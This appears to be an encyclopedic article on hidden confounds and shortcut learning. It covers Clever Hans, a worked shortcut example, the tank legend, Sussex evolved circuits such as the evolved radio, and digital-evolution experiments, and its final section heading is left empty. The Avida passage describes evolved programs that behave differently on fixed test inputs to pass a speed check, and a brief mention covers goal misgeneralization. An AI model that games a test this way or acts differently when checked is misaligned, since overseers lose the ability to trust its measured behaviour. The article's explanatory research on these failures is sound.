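# Spurious correlations and hidden confounds in AI training environments

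## What a hidden confound is and why training picks it up

A machine-learning system learns from its training environment, which is everything it interacts with while it learns: the task, the data, the simulator or hardware, the scoring rule and the surroundings. No designer controls all of these. A feature nobody thought about, such as the order of the trials or the angle of a camera, may happen to correlate with success, and the system may come to depend on it instead of the feature the designers intended. This dependence is harmless and hard to see as long as the correlation holds, but the system can fail when it no longer does. Psychologists ran into this problem decades before computer scientists did, most famously with a horse called Clever Hans.

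### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, showed his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard every day, free of charge. Hans answered questions in German by tapping with his right forefoot or moving his head. When someone asked for 2/5 plus 1/2, he tapped nine and then ten. He gave the factors of 28, worked out dates, spelled words using a numbered table of letters and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. He also answered strangers while von Osten was away, which made a circus trick seem unlikely. That September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, reported that it had found no deliberate signalling.

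The experiments that settled the matter followed in the autumn, and Pfungst (1911) describes them in *Clever Hans*. An ordinary question presented the horse with both a problem and a person who knew the answer. Pfungst separated the two by running some trials in which the questioner knew the answer and others in which nobody present did. He alternated the two kinds of trial so that no one could blame poor results on a tired or nervous horse.

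When shown numerals on cards, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner had seen the card and in 8% of 49 trials if nobody had. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of the 31 sums right. When the men repeated the sums knowing the totals, he got 29 right.

To find out how the answer was getting from the questioner to Hans, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 2 of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the signal. After posing a problem, a questioner leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner's head jerked very slightly upward, and Hans stopped.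 As a last check, Pfungst produced wrong answers on purpose. When he asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

Von Osten had sincerely tried to teach Hans arithmetic, using wooden pins, a counting frame and spoken numbers. Pfungst did not see those lessons and had to reconstruct them, but his account is plausible. The pins, balls and words kept changing, while the movement of von Osten's body at the final tap was the "one constant element". Hans got a piece of carrot or bread whenever he stopped tapping at that movement, so he learned to respond to it instead of learning arithmetic.

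The trainer, von Osten, never noticed his own movement because it was involuntary and tiny. Pfungst thought it had shrunk over the years as Hans answered better and von Osten became less tense. Pfungst made the same movement and did not know it until he saw it in von Osten. Almost everything Hans did also had an innocent explanation. He tapped faster for large numbers, which looked like impatience to finish a long count, but von Osten leaned further forward when he expected a large number, and the lean set the pace. An answer that was off by one looked like a miscount. Von Osten once ran the decisive experiment himself. He told Hans to count to 7, announced that he would stand up straight at 5, and did this five times. Hans stopped each time von Osten straightened up, which von Osten put down to a caprice of the horse.

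### The vocabulary

Most of the terms that machine-learning researchers use for this problem fit Hans fairly well. A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which an agent turns what it observes into actions. The intended feature is the information that the designers want the agent to act on, which for Hans was the numbers in the question. An incidental cue is a feature that predicts success in training but that the designers did not mean to matter, like the jerk of the head. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between such a cue and the right action that holds in training but may not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a policy that succeeds in training by using the cue instead of the intended feature.

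A distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets later. Hans met one when his questioner did not know the answer, and his score fell from near perfect to almost nothing.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one feature, with the others held fixed, to see whether behaviour depends on it. Pfungst made one when he stayed bent until the fourteenth tap. An ablation removes or freezes part of the input, or part of the system, to see whether performance drops. The blinders were an ablation, and they also show how an ablation can mislead. The first pair that von Osten allowed was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could say whether Hans had seen the questioner. Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, so Hans seemed not to need to see the questioner.

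In the broad sense, a hidden confound is an unnoticed feature of a training or test setup that could also explain good performance. In the narrow sense, from the study of cause and effect, it is an unobserved common cause of two variables.

### Four faults that look alike

Several problems can make a system do well in training and badly afterwards, and people often confuse them.

*Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives a driving example of an unobserved common cause. Brightness and traffic do not cause each other, but both depend on the sun and on people's daily habits, which a driving agent usually does not observe. If the roads in its training data are busy by day and quiet by night, the agent can learn to treat darkness as a sign of light traffic. The policy then fails when a special event fills the roads at night. An agent that learns by trial and error can often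 unlearn a false link, but not this one, because steering and braking cannot change the time of day.

Ding and colleagues also built versions of the problem for a simulated robot arm. In one lifting task, the red block was always on the right during training and the green block was always on the left. When the group swapped the blocks, soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for learning from rewards, failed, but a variant they had designed to resist such correlations still succeeded.

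Leaked answers are a different fault, in which the answer itself reaches the system by a route that will be missing in real use. If X-rays of one patient appear in both the training and the test data, a network can score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Pfungst ran into a leak when he asked the horse Hans for the weekdays of fourteen dates, believing that nobody present knew them. Hans got four right, and his keeper, who was standing by, had known those four.

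When a bug in a simulator links an action to reward, the link is causal rather than coincidental, but it exists only in that simulator. Suppose an error in the collision code gives a simulated robot free energy whenever it jams a foot into the floor. Jamming the foot then makes the robot go faster inside the simulator.

A badly chosen reward differs from a hidden confound because the fault is in the scoring rule itself, and the designers could have found it by thinking harder about that rule. For example, if they reward a cleaning robot for each gram of dust it picks up, the robot may score highest by emptying its bag on the carpet and picking the dust up again.

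Common causes, leaks and simulator bugs all count as hidden confounds in the broad sense, because each provides an explanation for good performance that the designers missed. A bad reward on its own does not count. It helps to imagine keeping the scoring rule but letting the overlooked feature vary freely, plugging the leak or fixing the bug. The fault lay in the rest of the environment if the intended behaviour now earns the highest score, and in the reward if dumping dust still does.

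The test is not always decisive. Von Osten gave his horse a carrot for the right number of taps. He arguably rewarded the wrong thing, since he wanted calculation and rewarded tapping. It is equally fair to say that the reward was fine and the problem was the courtyard, where someone who knew the answer was always present. A rule such as "reward the distance travelled" is similarly hard to classify, since it is sensible under real physics and becomes a bad rule only in a simulator with a bug that turns falling over into distance. Two related problems also overlap with hidden confounds. In causal confusion, an imitator treats something that merely accompanies or follows an expert's action as the reason for it. In goal misgeneralization, an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

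### The condition a sound policy meets

Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, put the idea into symbols. They treat what a robot observes as a combination of an intended feature *u* and a cue *v*. When a robot has to pick something up, *u* might be the shape and position of the object and *v* the texture of the background that always appeared behind it in training. Writing *a* for the action, a sound policy satisfies

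P(a | u, v) = P(a | u).

Once the intended feature *u* is known, also knowing the cue *v* should not change the probability of any action. A shortcut violates this condition. Tong and colleagues measure the size of the violation with conditional mutual information, I(a; v | u), which is zero when the condition holds and grows with how much the cue reveals about the action beyond what the intended feature reveals.

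Checking the equation requires cases with the same *u* and different values of *v*. If each object in the training data appeared against only its own background, there are no such cases, and the training data can't be used to tell whether the policy depends on the object or the background. To find out, somebody has to put a familiar object in front of an unfamiliar background and watch what the robot does.

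Tong and colleagues give two conditions for a shortcut to arise. The cue and the intended feature must be correlated in the training data, so that P(u, v) differs from P(u)P(v), and the cue must be more available, meaning easier for the learning algorithm to extract. They also show how a feature can get a head start in a simple linear model trained by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce error. The first steps change each feature's weight in proportion to the feature's covariance with the correct output. A feature that varies widely across the data and roughly tracks the right answer therefore gains weight early, even if it has nothing to do with the task. The proof covers only the first steps of a linear model, so for deep networks it merely suggests a possible mechanism.

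### A worked example

Training can also favor a cue because it is more reliable than the intended feature. For example, an agent might have to go left or right in each episode, with each side equally likely to be correct. The intended feature is the position of an obstacle, which the agent can read correctly from its camera 90% of the time. A light on the wall points to the correct side in 95% of training episodes, for some reason the designers never noticed.

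A policy that follows the light earns the reward in 95% of episodes, compared with 90% for a policy that follows the obstacle. Training therefore favors following the light, because it selects policies only by the reward they earn.

If the two sources err independently, the agent can do no better by using both than by following the light and ignoring the obstacle. Out of 1,000 episodes, they disagree in about 140. The light is right in 95 of those and the obstacle reading in 45, so the agent should follow the light when they disagree. When they agree, it makes no difference which one the agent follows.

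Now someone rewires the building, and the light comes on at random.

| Policy | Training episodes | Held-out episodes from the same environment | After the light becomes random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the light | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| Follows the obstacle | 90% | 90% | 90% |

When a change erases the correlation, the shortcut does no better than chance, while the intended policy performs as well as before. A change can also reverse the correlation, as happened when Ding and colleagues swapped the sides of their blocks. The light then always pointed the wrong way, so an agent that relied on it would never choose correctly.

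The middle column of the table shows why competent people miss such failures. The usual safeguard in machine learning is to set some episodes aside, train on the rest, and then score the policy on the ones set aside. This catches overfitting, in which a system memorises its training examples and learns nothing that carries over to new ones. It does not catch the shortcut, because the held-out episodes come from the same building with the same wiring. The light is right in 95% of them too, so the test ranks the policies in the wrong order. With 1,000 held-out episodes, the expected result is 950 successes against 900, a gap that chance would rarely close, and a test with 100,000 would only make the designers more certain of the wrong conclusion.

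Hans had passed a test of this kind. When strangers questioned him in his master's absence and got correct answers, many observers took it as proof that no signals were involved. But the strangers who succeeded made the same movements as his master, von Osten, so the cue was still present.

Designers who know about the light can easily fix the problem in the example. Suppose they set the light at random in a share *s* of the training episodes, and the agent cannot tell which ones. The shortcut then earns 0.95(1 − *s*) + 0.5*s*, or 0.95 − 0.45*s*, which falls below 0.90 once *s* passes one ninth. Randomising the light in 12% of episodes is therefore enough to make relying on the obstacle the better-rewarded policy. Domain randomization applies this idea by randomly varying many features of a simulator during training. But the designers have to include the light among those features, and in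 the example they had never noticed that it mattered.

### The tanks and the weather

Computer scientists often illustrate hidden confounds with a story that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of artificial intelligence, told with Stuart Dreyfus in 1992. In the early days of neural networks, they wrote, the US Army trained one to recognise tanks half-hidden behind trees. The network did well, even on photographs that the researchers had kept out of its training. Then the researchers took new pictures in the same woods, and it failed completely. Eventually someone noticed that the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and the ones without tanks from a cloudy day, so the network had learned to tell sunny pictures from cloudy ones.

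The tank story probably never happened, though it is a nearly perfect illustration. It matches the table above column by column: success in training, success on held-out photographs that shared the same weather, and failure once the weather no longer matched the presence of tanks. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects 25 years of retellings, finds that they contradict one another on almost every point. The events take place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the 1991 Gulf War. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. In some versions the tank pictures come from the cloudy day. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, told the story in 2011 without any weather, and blamed two rolls of film that a laboratory had developed differently. No version names the researchers or a report, and those that cite a source lead back only to a recent retelling such as the Dreyfus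 one.

In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and his colleague N. C. Randall did build a system at Philco-Ford to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Related reports from the project describe a processing step that removes absolute brightness, which would have made the legendary mistake difficult to make. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin said that the tank story came from him. By his account, about fifty years earlier he had stood up after a talk in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks and suggested that the network was only distinguishing bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not say that anyone checked.

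The essay proposes that a question from the audience came to be told as fact as people repeated it. This account is persuasive but partly inference, since Fredkin did not name the speaker and the link to Kanal and Randall is a guess. The missing records are also weaker evidence because the Army classified the reports, although there has been half a century for them to come out.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* also argues that the story exaggerates the danger, and that systems which optimise for the wrong objective are a larger worry than biased data. An image classifier usually loses some but not all of its accuracy when researchers move it to a different collection of photographs. In one comparison from 2011, a car detector's score fell from 57% to 36%. The essay also argues that modern image networks should resist a trick as crude as overall brightness, partly because they train on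 huge and varied collections in which no single trick works for long. Robot training data often lack this variety, as Tong and colleagues note, because collecting demonstrations in the real world is expensive and the same few backgrounds, textures and lighting conditions keep recurring. The essay's advice to stop repeating the tank story and use documented cases instead is sound.

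## Evolved circuits that depended on their laboratory

In some of the best-documented cases, researchers at the University of Sussex in the 1990s let a computer design circuits by trial and error on real hardware instead of in a simulation. Several of the resulting circuits depended on a physical feature of the laboratory that nobody had regarded as part of the design, such as room temperature or radio waves from a nearby computer.

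### How a circuit evolves on a chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip containing a grid of small cells. Bits in the chip's memory determine what each cell does and which of its neighbours it takes input from, so software can change the circuit by writing new bits.

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the first circuit evolved directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 cells on a Xilinx XC6216. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so the whole circuit took 1,800. No combination of bits could damage the chip, so he could safely load random configurations.

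The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock or a few external components to time the input, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, but the tones' periods are about five orders of magnitude longer. Many people thought 100 such cells could not distinguish the tones on their own.

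He searched for a solution with a genetic algorithm, a method loosely modelled on natural selection:

1. Generate 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the chip and play ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in an order shuffled afresh every time. Measure the output voltage over each tone.
3. Give the circuit a score for how much its average output differs between the two frequencies.
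4. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Fill the other 49 places with offspring of the current strings, favouring parents with high scores. Some offspring combine two parents, and random mutation flips an average of 2.7 bits in each.
5. Go back to step 2.

The score was

fitness = (1/10) |k₁ Σ i(1 kHz) − k₂ Σ i(10 kHz)|,

where each *i* is the output voltage added up over one tone and each sum covers five tones. Because of the absolute value, it made no difference which tone got the high voltage.

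Thompson set the constants k₁ and k₂ about 0.7% apart, rather than equal, to correct for a bias in his measuring equipment. The equipment responded slightly differently to fast and slow square waves, so a useless circuit that passed its input straight through to its output earned a small score. With equal constants, the search got stuck on such circuits, so he adjusted the constants until a plain wire scored zero. Because this hidden confound kept the experiment from working, it was easier to notice than one that helps a circuit do well.

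Testing one circuit took about five seconds, and the whole run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. By generation 220 the best one was basically copying its input to its output. By generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. At generation 3,500 the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, which disappeared by about generation 4,100.

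The signals along the way would have looked absurd to a digital designer. A logic gate is an amplifier made of a few transistors, and designers follow rules that keep it either fully on or fully off. The score did not require circuits to follow those rules, so the search could also settle on ones that relied on how transistors behave between those two states.

### Freezing the cells

To find out how the final circuit worked, Thompson first traced its wiring and found that only about half of the cells and wires had any path to the output. He then ran a program that picked a cell at random, froze its output at 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. The program released the cell if performance dropped and otherwise left it frozen, then picked another. Thompson built up the largest set of cells that he could freeze together without changing the circuit's behaviour, which left only 32 cells unfrozen.

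This is a form of ablation, and it nearly failed because some cells in the top left corner had so little individual effect that freezing one lowered the score by less than the measurement noise. The program froze them one after another, and the combined damage was quite noticeable. Thompson had to check these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time to catch occasional spikes.

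Some of the cells that Thompson could not freeze had no path to the output. Freezing the ones in the top left corner caused stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Freezing one at the bottom right severely damaged the circuit, although nothing used the result that this cell computed. Two working connections also ran through the cell, but he left those in place. He suspected that the cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling.

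Popular accounts usually give other numbers. Freethought Blogs' *Artificial evolution looks an awful lot like the natural kind* (2007), for example, quotes a version with 37 working gates and five disconnected cells. Some retellings add that disabling any one of the five destroyed the circuit's ability to tell the tones apart. In Thompson's account, only disabling the cell at the bottom right had such a severe effect.

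Thompson later spent months analysing the circuit with his colleague Paul Layzell. They found that all the disconnected cells lay on or right beside the path of signals whose timing was critical, and that changing the delays of those signals in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells. They never fully explained how the circuit measured time. It was completely inactive during an input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, its output was correct for the pulse's length. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate small chips worked. Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* mentions a possible explanation, parasitic capacitance, which is the small amount of charge that wires and transistors store even though they weren't designed to.

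### Warming, cooling and moving the circuit

The chip's temperature stayed within about 5 °C of 31.2 °C during the run. At 31.2 °C, the final circuit's output was steady at 5 volts for every frequency above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for every frequency below 1.6 kHz, so it separated the two tones with a comfortable margin. Thompson then heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and the output for the high tone began to drop briefly to 0 volts. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output for the low tone began to jump briefly to 5 volts. The circuit had no clock, so it could measure time only by the speed of its own components, which varies with temperature. It worked perfectly across the 10 °C range in which it had evolved, and Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more.

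He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best circuit also got worse, but another one worked perfectly. The 1996 paper does not report a test on a second chip. When Thompson and Layzell later tried the circuit on another chip of the same model, its performance deteriorated.

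Strictly speaking, temperature was a background condition rather than an incidental cue, since it gave no information about which tone was playing. It varied little while the circuits were evolving, so a circuit that needed 31 °C could score the same as one that would work at any temperature, and the search did not favor the second.

### The evolved radio

Layzell wanted hardware that was easier to study than a commercial chip. Layzell (1998) explains in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* that researchers have no control over an FPGA's architecture and can reach only a small part of it with test equipment. His motherboard was a grid of electronic switches that a desktop computer could set to connect plug-in components in any combination.

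Bird and Layzell describe an experiment to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal of its own, from ten transistors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. Engineers normally set an oscillator's frequency with a capacitor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so the aim was to do without them.

Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate. In early trials Layzell had rewarded only oscillation, and the search had nothing to build on. He therefore decided to reward a strong output signal as well, even if the signal was pure noise. For any signal above 60 Hz, the score was

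fitness = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|).

Here *a* is the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency and *k* a constant. The last bracket is largest when the frequency is exactly 25 kHz. The ratio of the lowest measured frequency to the highest is 1 for a perfectly steady signal and smaller for an unsteady one. At or below 60 Hz, a circuit's score was only *a*.

Layzell chose the 60 Hz limit to exclude interference from the British mains supply, which runs at 50 Hz. But each measurement consisted of 20 samples taken 100 microseconds apart, so the test of steadiness covered only 2 milliseconds.

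Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with a signal of at least 100 millivolts. Some other circuits scored well, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The signals were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score, but not over longer periods.

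A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. The copper tracks on the motherboard served as the aerial, and an open switch, with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, provided the input. Bird and Layzell confirmed the high resistance by observing that the output voltage of many of the circuits that did not oscillate rose when someone held a hand near them, and fell again if the person was earthed.

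The scoring rule helped produce the radios because it rewarded amplification before there was anything useful to amplify. It still ranked a strong, steady 25 kHz oscillator above a weak, wavering copy of someone else's signal. But a circuit could become an amplifier through a series of small improvements, and an amplifier in that room could pick up a signal that looked like an oscillation for 2 milliseconds. In a shielded room, amplifiers would not have had this advantage under the same rule. A longer measurement would also have exposed the fluctuating frequency.

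### The oscilloscope and the soldering iron

In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to watch them. Although an oscilloscope is supposed to leave a circuit undisturbed, a tiny current flows through it to ground, and these circuits had evolved with that path in place. To check this explanation, he simulated the circuit with an ordinary resistance in place of the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

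It was harder to explain why some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering, but a tiny disturbance apparently still got through. Bird and Layzell report that after they loaded the circuit onto the motherboard again, it worked whether the iron was on or off, so it did not need the iron, although the story is often told as if it did. The circuit failed if the computer set the switches in a different order from the original. It seems to have depended on an electrical charge that built up only when the switches closed in a particular sequence, and unplugging the iron probably disturbed that charge.

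Even the successful oscillators depended on their particular parts. When the researchers replaced the transistors with others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30%. The circuit did not oscillate in a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected to find.

### A failure or a discovery

From an engineering standpoint, these circuits failed to generalize. A 25 kHz oscillator should keep running when nearby computers are switched off. A tone detector that works only at mild temperatures, or only on one copy of a chip, is of little use in a telephone. Bird and Layzell acknowledge that their circuits do not always generalize well, and compare them to organisms adapted to a habitat where conditions hardly vary.

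But Bird and Layzell also regard the radio as a discovery. The search had made a sensor for radio waves out of parts meant for other purposes, much as the small bones of the mammalian ear evolved from parts of the jaw. They knew of only one earlier device that had developed a new sensor in this way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes into a dish of iron salts, where threads of metal grew along the paths of the current. By supplying more current whenever the behaviour improved, he trained the dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone.

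They argue that a simulation could not in practice have produced either device. Whoever writes a simulation has to specify which features of the surroundings exist and how each one affects the sensors. Programmers leave out whatever they consider irrelevant to keep the program fast enough to run. The search can choose among the listed possibilities but cannot add to them. In Layzell's laboratory, a circuit could pick up radio waves without anyone having listed them.

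This argument is convincing for physical effects that the programmer leaves out, but a simulation can still behave in ways its programmer never intended.

Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) make a broader case for the same approach in *Explorations in design space*. They argue that conventional methods keep engineers within small regions of the space of possible circuits, and that evolutionary search can reach some of the others, which may contain better designs. The tone detector supports them to some extent, since it used 32 cells and no clock to do something many people had thought impossible with 100. The radio's value is more limited. Layzell told Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) that he had reacted with "a mixture of respect and humor", but he had asked for an oscillator and did not get one. The radio became a discovery only once people had worked out what it was, because its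 score alone would have made it look like a fairly good oscillator.

### Evolving on several chips at once

In 1996, Thompson already planned to remedy this by testing every candidate on about ten chips from different production batches, each at a different temperature, and varying the supply voltage. A circuit would then score well only if it worked under all these conditions. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would take no longer.

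Two years later, Thompson reported on a smaller version of the plan in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), using an apparatus called the Evolvatron. He took the final population from the tone experiment and evolved it further on five chips, which he kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to tolerate. These conditions included temperature, supply voltage, differences in manufacture and packaging, nearby electronics, the load on the output and the position on the chip. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases, though the circuits were not guaranteed to cope with every combination of conditions.

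In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, Thompson and Layzell (2000) then repeated the task under a range of conditions and added a 6 MHz clock signal that circuits could use or ignore. The circuit that evolved used the clock, and it behaved exactly the same in a standard digital simulation as on the chip. The original circuit had never worked in simulation, so the new one evidently relied much less on the quirks of the silicon. Because the clock was also new, the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the varied conditions.

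Like domain randomization, this method covers only the conditions that someone has thought of. Thompson varied conditions that he knew, partly from earlier tests, could affect the circuit. Before the incident with the soldering iron, probably no one would have thought to include one.

### Recent replications

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon after these experiments, and manufacturers stopped publishing what the configuration bits of their chips meant. Such work largely stopped for about two decades. It became possible again after programmers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and presented their results in 2015.

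In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) began by comparing four iCE40 chips of the same model. They loaded the same hand-designed oscillator onto each, under the same room conditions, and measured frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz. A circuit that depends on exact timing would therefore run under different conditions on every chip.

They then evolved an oscillator on one chip, scoring each circuit by how close its number of pulses in one second came to a target. The best circuit reached the target, but its output sat at a high voltage and dipped at uneven intervals, and the counter registered a pulse each time the voltage recovered. Like Layzell's 2-millisecond window, this measurement missed part of what the researchers wanted from an oscillator.

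Whitley and colleagues copied the circuit to three other chips. It produced no measurable output on two and ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit started only after several minutes, as the chip approached its normal temperature.

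The tone detector itself took longer to reproduce. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* lists its replication as work in progress. In 2022, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reported success on an iCE40, with a set-up that could load more than 130 times as many circuits per second as earlier approaches.

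## Digital organisms that exploited the order of trials and fixed test inputs

The circuits evolved at Sussex came to depend on the temperature and radio waves of a real laboratory. Programs that evolve inside a computer have no such surroundings, but an experimenter still has to choose the order of the trials and the numbers used in a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes two experiments in which evolving programs exploited these choices and succeeded without doing what the experimenters wanted. Neither experiment involved a bug, unlike other cases in the collection where creatures exploited errors in the simulated physics.

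### Learning which food is poisonous

Neural networks tend to lose an old skill when they learn a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, tested whether networks with fairly separate modules forget less. Each network controlled a simulated organism that met one item of food at a time and either ate it or left it. Summer had four items and winter had four different ones, two nutritious and two poisonous in each season. The organism met each of the season's items once a day. A season lasted five days and a life lasted three years, so each organism made 120 decisions.

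Eight of the network's ten inputs identified the item. Of the other two, one became active after the organism ate a nutritious item and the other after it ate a poisonous one. Neither became active if the organism left the item alone. An organism scored 0.5 if it ate everything or nothing, and 1 if it made no mistakes.

The wiring evolved over 20,000 generations, and some connections also changed in strength during an organism's life. The group wanted the organisms to learn about food from experience during their lives. If apples had always been nutritious, selection could have built a preference for apples into the wiring, leaving the organisms nothing to learn. The group therefore randomly reassigned which items were nutritious and which were poisonous in every generation.

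But at first, according to Lehman and colleagues, nutritious and poisonous items always alternated. Reassigning them changed which items were poisonous but not when a poisonous one would appear. Networks evolved that scored highly although they had almost no connections or internal neurons and ignored most of their sensory inputs. They reversed the last result, so the organisms ate every other item.

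With the inputs in the 2015 paper, a network could do this by eating unless the previous item gave a reward. This rule requires little more than a built-in tendency to eat and one path from the reward input that suppresses that tendency. It uses none of the eight inputs that identify the food.

Alternation is an easy mistake to make because it is often good practice, as it was in Pfungst's trials with Clever Hans. But when trials strictly alternate, an organism that learns the result of each meal can predict the next trial.

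### Eight items in two orders

Suppose items A and B are nutritious, C and D are poisonous, and two organisms each meet every item twice. One follows the alternating rule. The other is a true learner, which tries each new item once and remembers the result. In the table, × marks a mistake.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items in alternating order | A | C | B | D | A | C | B | D | |
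| Alternating rule | eat | leave | eat | leave | eat | leave | eat | leave | 8 of 8 |
| True learner | eat | eat × | eat | eat × | eat | leave | eat | leave | 6 of 8 |
| Items in random order | C | A | B | D | A | D | C | B | |
| Alternating rule | eat × | eat | leave × | eat × | eat | leave | eat × | eat | 4 of 8 |
| True learner | eat × | eat | eat | eat × | eat | leave | leave | eat | 6 of 8 |

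When the items alternate, the rule does better than learning, because the learner has to taste each poison once to identify it. A longer life narrows the gap but does not close it. Over 120 decisions, a learner that never forgot anything would make four mistakes and score 0.97, while the rule would still score 1. Selection would therefore favor the rule even if learning were just as easy to evolve.

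Lehman and colleagues report that randomizing the order easily solved the problem. Some pattern remained, because the published experiment randomizes the order within each day but still includes exactly two nutritious and two poisonous items per day. After a nutritious item, the next one that day is poisonous two times out of three. Across the six possible arrangements of a day, the alternating rule is right in 13 of 24 decisions, or 54%. A learner that forgot everything at the end of each season would still get 90% of decisions right, so the remaining pattern was too weak to matter.

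### What the wiring revealed

High scores could not have exposed the problem. Ellefsen and colleagues tested their final networks in 80 new lifetimes with newly assigned foods, but if the items had still alternated, the rule would have passed that test too. The networks' wiring looked wrong. They had almost no connections, and most of their food inputs led nowhere, so they could hardly have been telling the foods apart. In the published experiment, with the order randomized, the best networks had a median of 82 out of 150 possible connections, or 35.5 when the group also selected for few connections.

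Size alone would have been weaker evidence, because the group selected for few connections in one version of the experiment, expecting this to produce modules, and a very small network might have looked like a success there. The mistake could also have produced a false answer to their main question. A network that follows the alternating rule has no memories of food to lose, so it would have seemed not to forget. The 2015 paper deals with a milder form of this problem. Networks that never learned anything had nothing to forget, so the group measured forgetting only in the best 50 of the 100 runs in each condition.

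One of their controls would probably have exposed the alternating rule as well. In this control, the group reset the relevant connections to random values at the end of every season, erasing what the organisms had learned. Networks selected for few connections scored 0.91 in the control and 0.94 in the normal experiment, where remembering last summer's foods helped. Networks that used the alternating rule would have scored the same in both, suggesting that they were not using memory.

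### A test that kept the wrong organisms

Charles Ofria of Michigan State University ran into a different problem with Avida, a software platform for evolution experiments. An organism in Avida is a short program that copies itself, with occasional mutations. It receives numbers as inputs and gets more processor time if it performs certain logical operations on them. Its replication rate is its share of processor time divided by the number of steps it needs to make one copy. In the standard setup, a simple operation doubles the organism's share and the hardest one multiplies it by 32.

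*Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* describes an effect called "survival of the flattest": at high mutation rates, slow populations that withstand mutations well tend to displace faster but more fragile ones. Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from speed, so he tried to stop his organisms from getting faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's replication rate in an isolated test environment, and eliminated the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent.

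Replication rates in the population held steady at first but later began to rise. Ofria eventually found that he had used the same inputs in every test, while the inputs in the main environment varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test inputs. They passed because the test eliminated only mutants that replicated too fast, and they then replicated faster than their parents in the main environment.

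Ofria compared this to playing dead, but the behavior requires no awareness of danger. The system eliminated organisms with mutations that made them faster everywhere. Organisms with mutations that made them faster only on inputs that differed from the test inputs survived and multiplied, because their test results didn't show the increase in speed.

The test results did not reveal the problem. Ofria noticed it because he also watched replication rates in the main population and expected them to stay flat. He might have noticed it sooner by comparing the two sets of measurements. If an organism's test result is zero but its offspring are spreading, something is wrong, because an organism that cannot replicate leaves no descendants.

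### Random inputs and partial performance

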